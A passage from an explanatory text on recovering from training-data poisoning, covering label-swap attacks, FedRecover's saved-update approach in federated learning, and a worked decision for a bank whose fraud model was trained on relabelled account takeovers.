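The defender should test new source-class inputs and the relabelled training examples separately. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on a tenth of the images in two CIFAR-100 classes, the models' predictions on new images hardly changed, but the models still misclassified training images from those two classes. At a bank, a customer's old, mislabelled account takeover might cause the model to miss a similar new one.

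### Recovering a federated model

After excluding a malicious client, a server can continue training, since the honest clients' updates often correct the error once the poisoning stops. If they don't, the server can restart training without that client, but every honest client then has to repeat its work, and some may no longer be available.

*FedRecover* (2022) uses information that the server saved during the original training to reduce this work. The server has to start saving before it knows of any attack. Keeping every update takes

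$$\text{storage} = \text{rounds} \times \text{clients per round} \times \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}.$$

Saving each client's update would take about 44 GB for 200 rounds with five clients per round, a network the size of ResNet18 and four bytes per parameter. With 500 rounds and 50 clients per round, it would take 1.1 TB. A federation that trains only the last layer needs far less storage, about 26 MB for the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis. Saving individual updates also rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

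The server cannot repair the model by adding up the saved updates with the malicious client's left out. Honest clients computed their updates on a poisoned model, so those updates partly counteract the attack. Suppose a model has one parameter that starts at 0. Four honest clients have a target of 1, one malicious client has a target of −1, and each sends an update of a tenth of the remaining distance to its target. When the server averages these updates, the parameter settles at 0.6, where each honest client still sends +0.04 every round. Adding up the average honest update from each of 50 rounds gives 2.60, while retraining for 50 rounds without the attacker gives 0.99.

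To avoid overshooting, the server has to estimate what each honest client would have sent from the new position $\theta'$ instead of the old one $\theta$. For a single gradient step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta_k(\theta') \approx \Delta_k(\theta) - \eta H_k(\theta' - \theta),$$

where $H_k$, the Hessian, describes how client $k$'s gradient changes as the parameters move. In the one-parameter example, $H_k = 1$ and the correction is exact. For ResNet18, $H_k$ would have more than 100 trillion entries, so a server can only approximate it. The error against full retraining can then grow from round to round, especially if the attack moved the model a long way. Asking honest clients for a fresh update now and then would limit the drift.

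*FedRecover* reports, from theory and experiments, that a server can use saved information to recover an accurate model efficiently. It leaves open how well the method would work against an attacker who plans for detection and recovery from the start. Recovery also depends on excluding the right clients, because if one malicious client remains, the server will replay its updates along with the honest ones.

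### A worked decision

Suppose a bank has confirmed that someone relabelled account takeovers as legitimate payments. Its refund records suggest the training data contains about 1,000 takeovers. Investigators check a random sample of 300 and find that 180 are mislabelled. That suggests about 600 of the 1,000 are mislabelled, of which the bank has identified 30%. Full retraining is expensive.

The bank should first look for a saved copy of the original labels. If an insider changed the labels after that copy was saved, restoring it corrects all 600 at once.

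Without such a copy, retraining now would waste money. Even if the bank corrected all 180 known false labels, 42% of takeovers would still be labelled "legitimate", and a network that memorises its training labels would let through about that share. To bring the figure down to 5%, the bank has to find about 550 of the 600 false labels. It should investigate the other 700 takeovers before it pays for a training run.

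Meanwhile, the model in use is missing takeovers. If the bank has a version from before the swap that still catches recent takeovers, restoring it is the quickest remedy. Otherwise, the bank can fine-tune a copy of the current model on the 300 verified takeovers, with their correct labels, and a much larger number of verified payments of other kinds. It should test the result on takeovers that happened after the training data were collected, because the model has already been trained on the 300.

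Suppose the fine-tuned copy catches 80% of these new takeovers, up from 35%, but wrongly flags 0.3% of legitimate payments instead of 0.1%. That is about 2,000 more false alarms per million legitimate payments. The bank might accept this if staff review flagged payments, but not if the system blocks them automatically. Unlearning adds little here. SSD did nothing against a swap, and the other methods would have only 30% of the false labels to work from, while the bank can already fine-tune on true labels.

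When investigators have found nearly all the false labels, the bank can correct them and retrain once. If they find only 80%, correction leaves a relabelled share of 12%. The bank could then retrain but stop early, before the network memorises the remaining errors, using recall on the new takeovers to decide when to stop.
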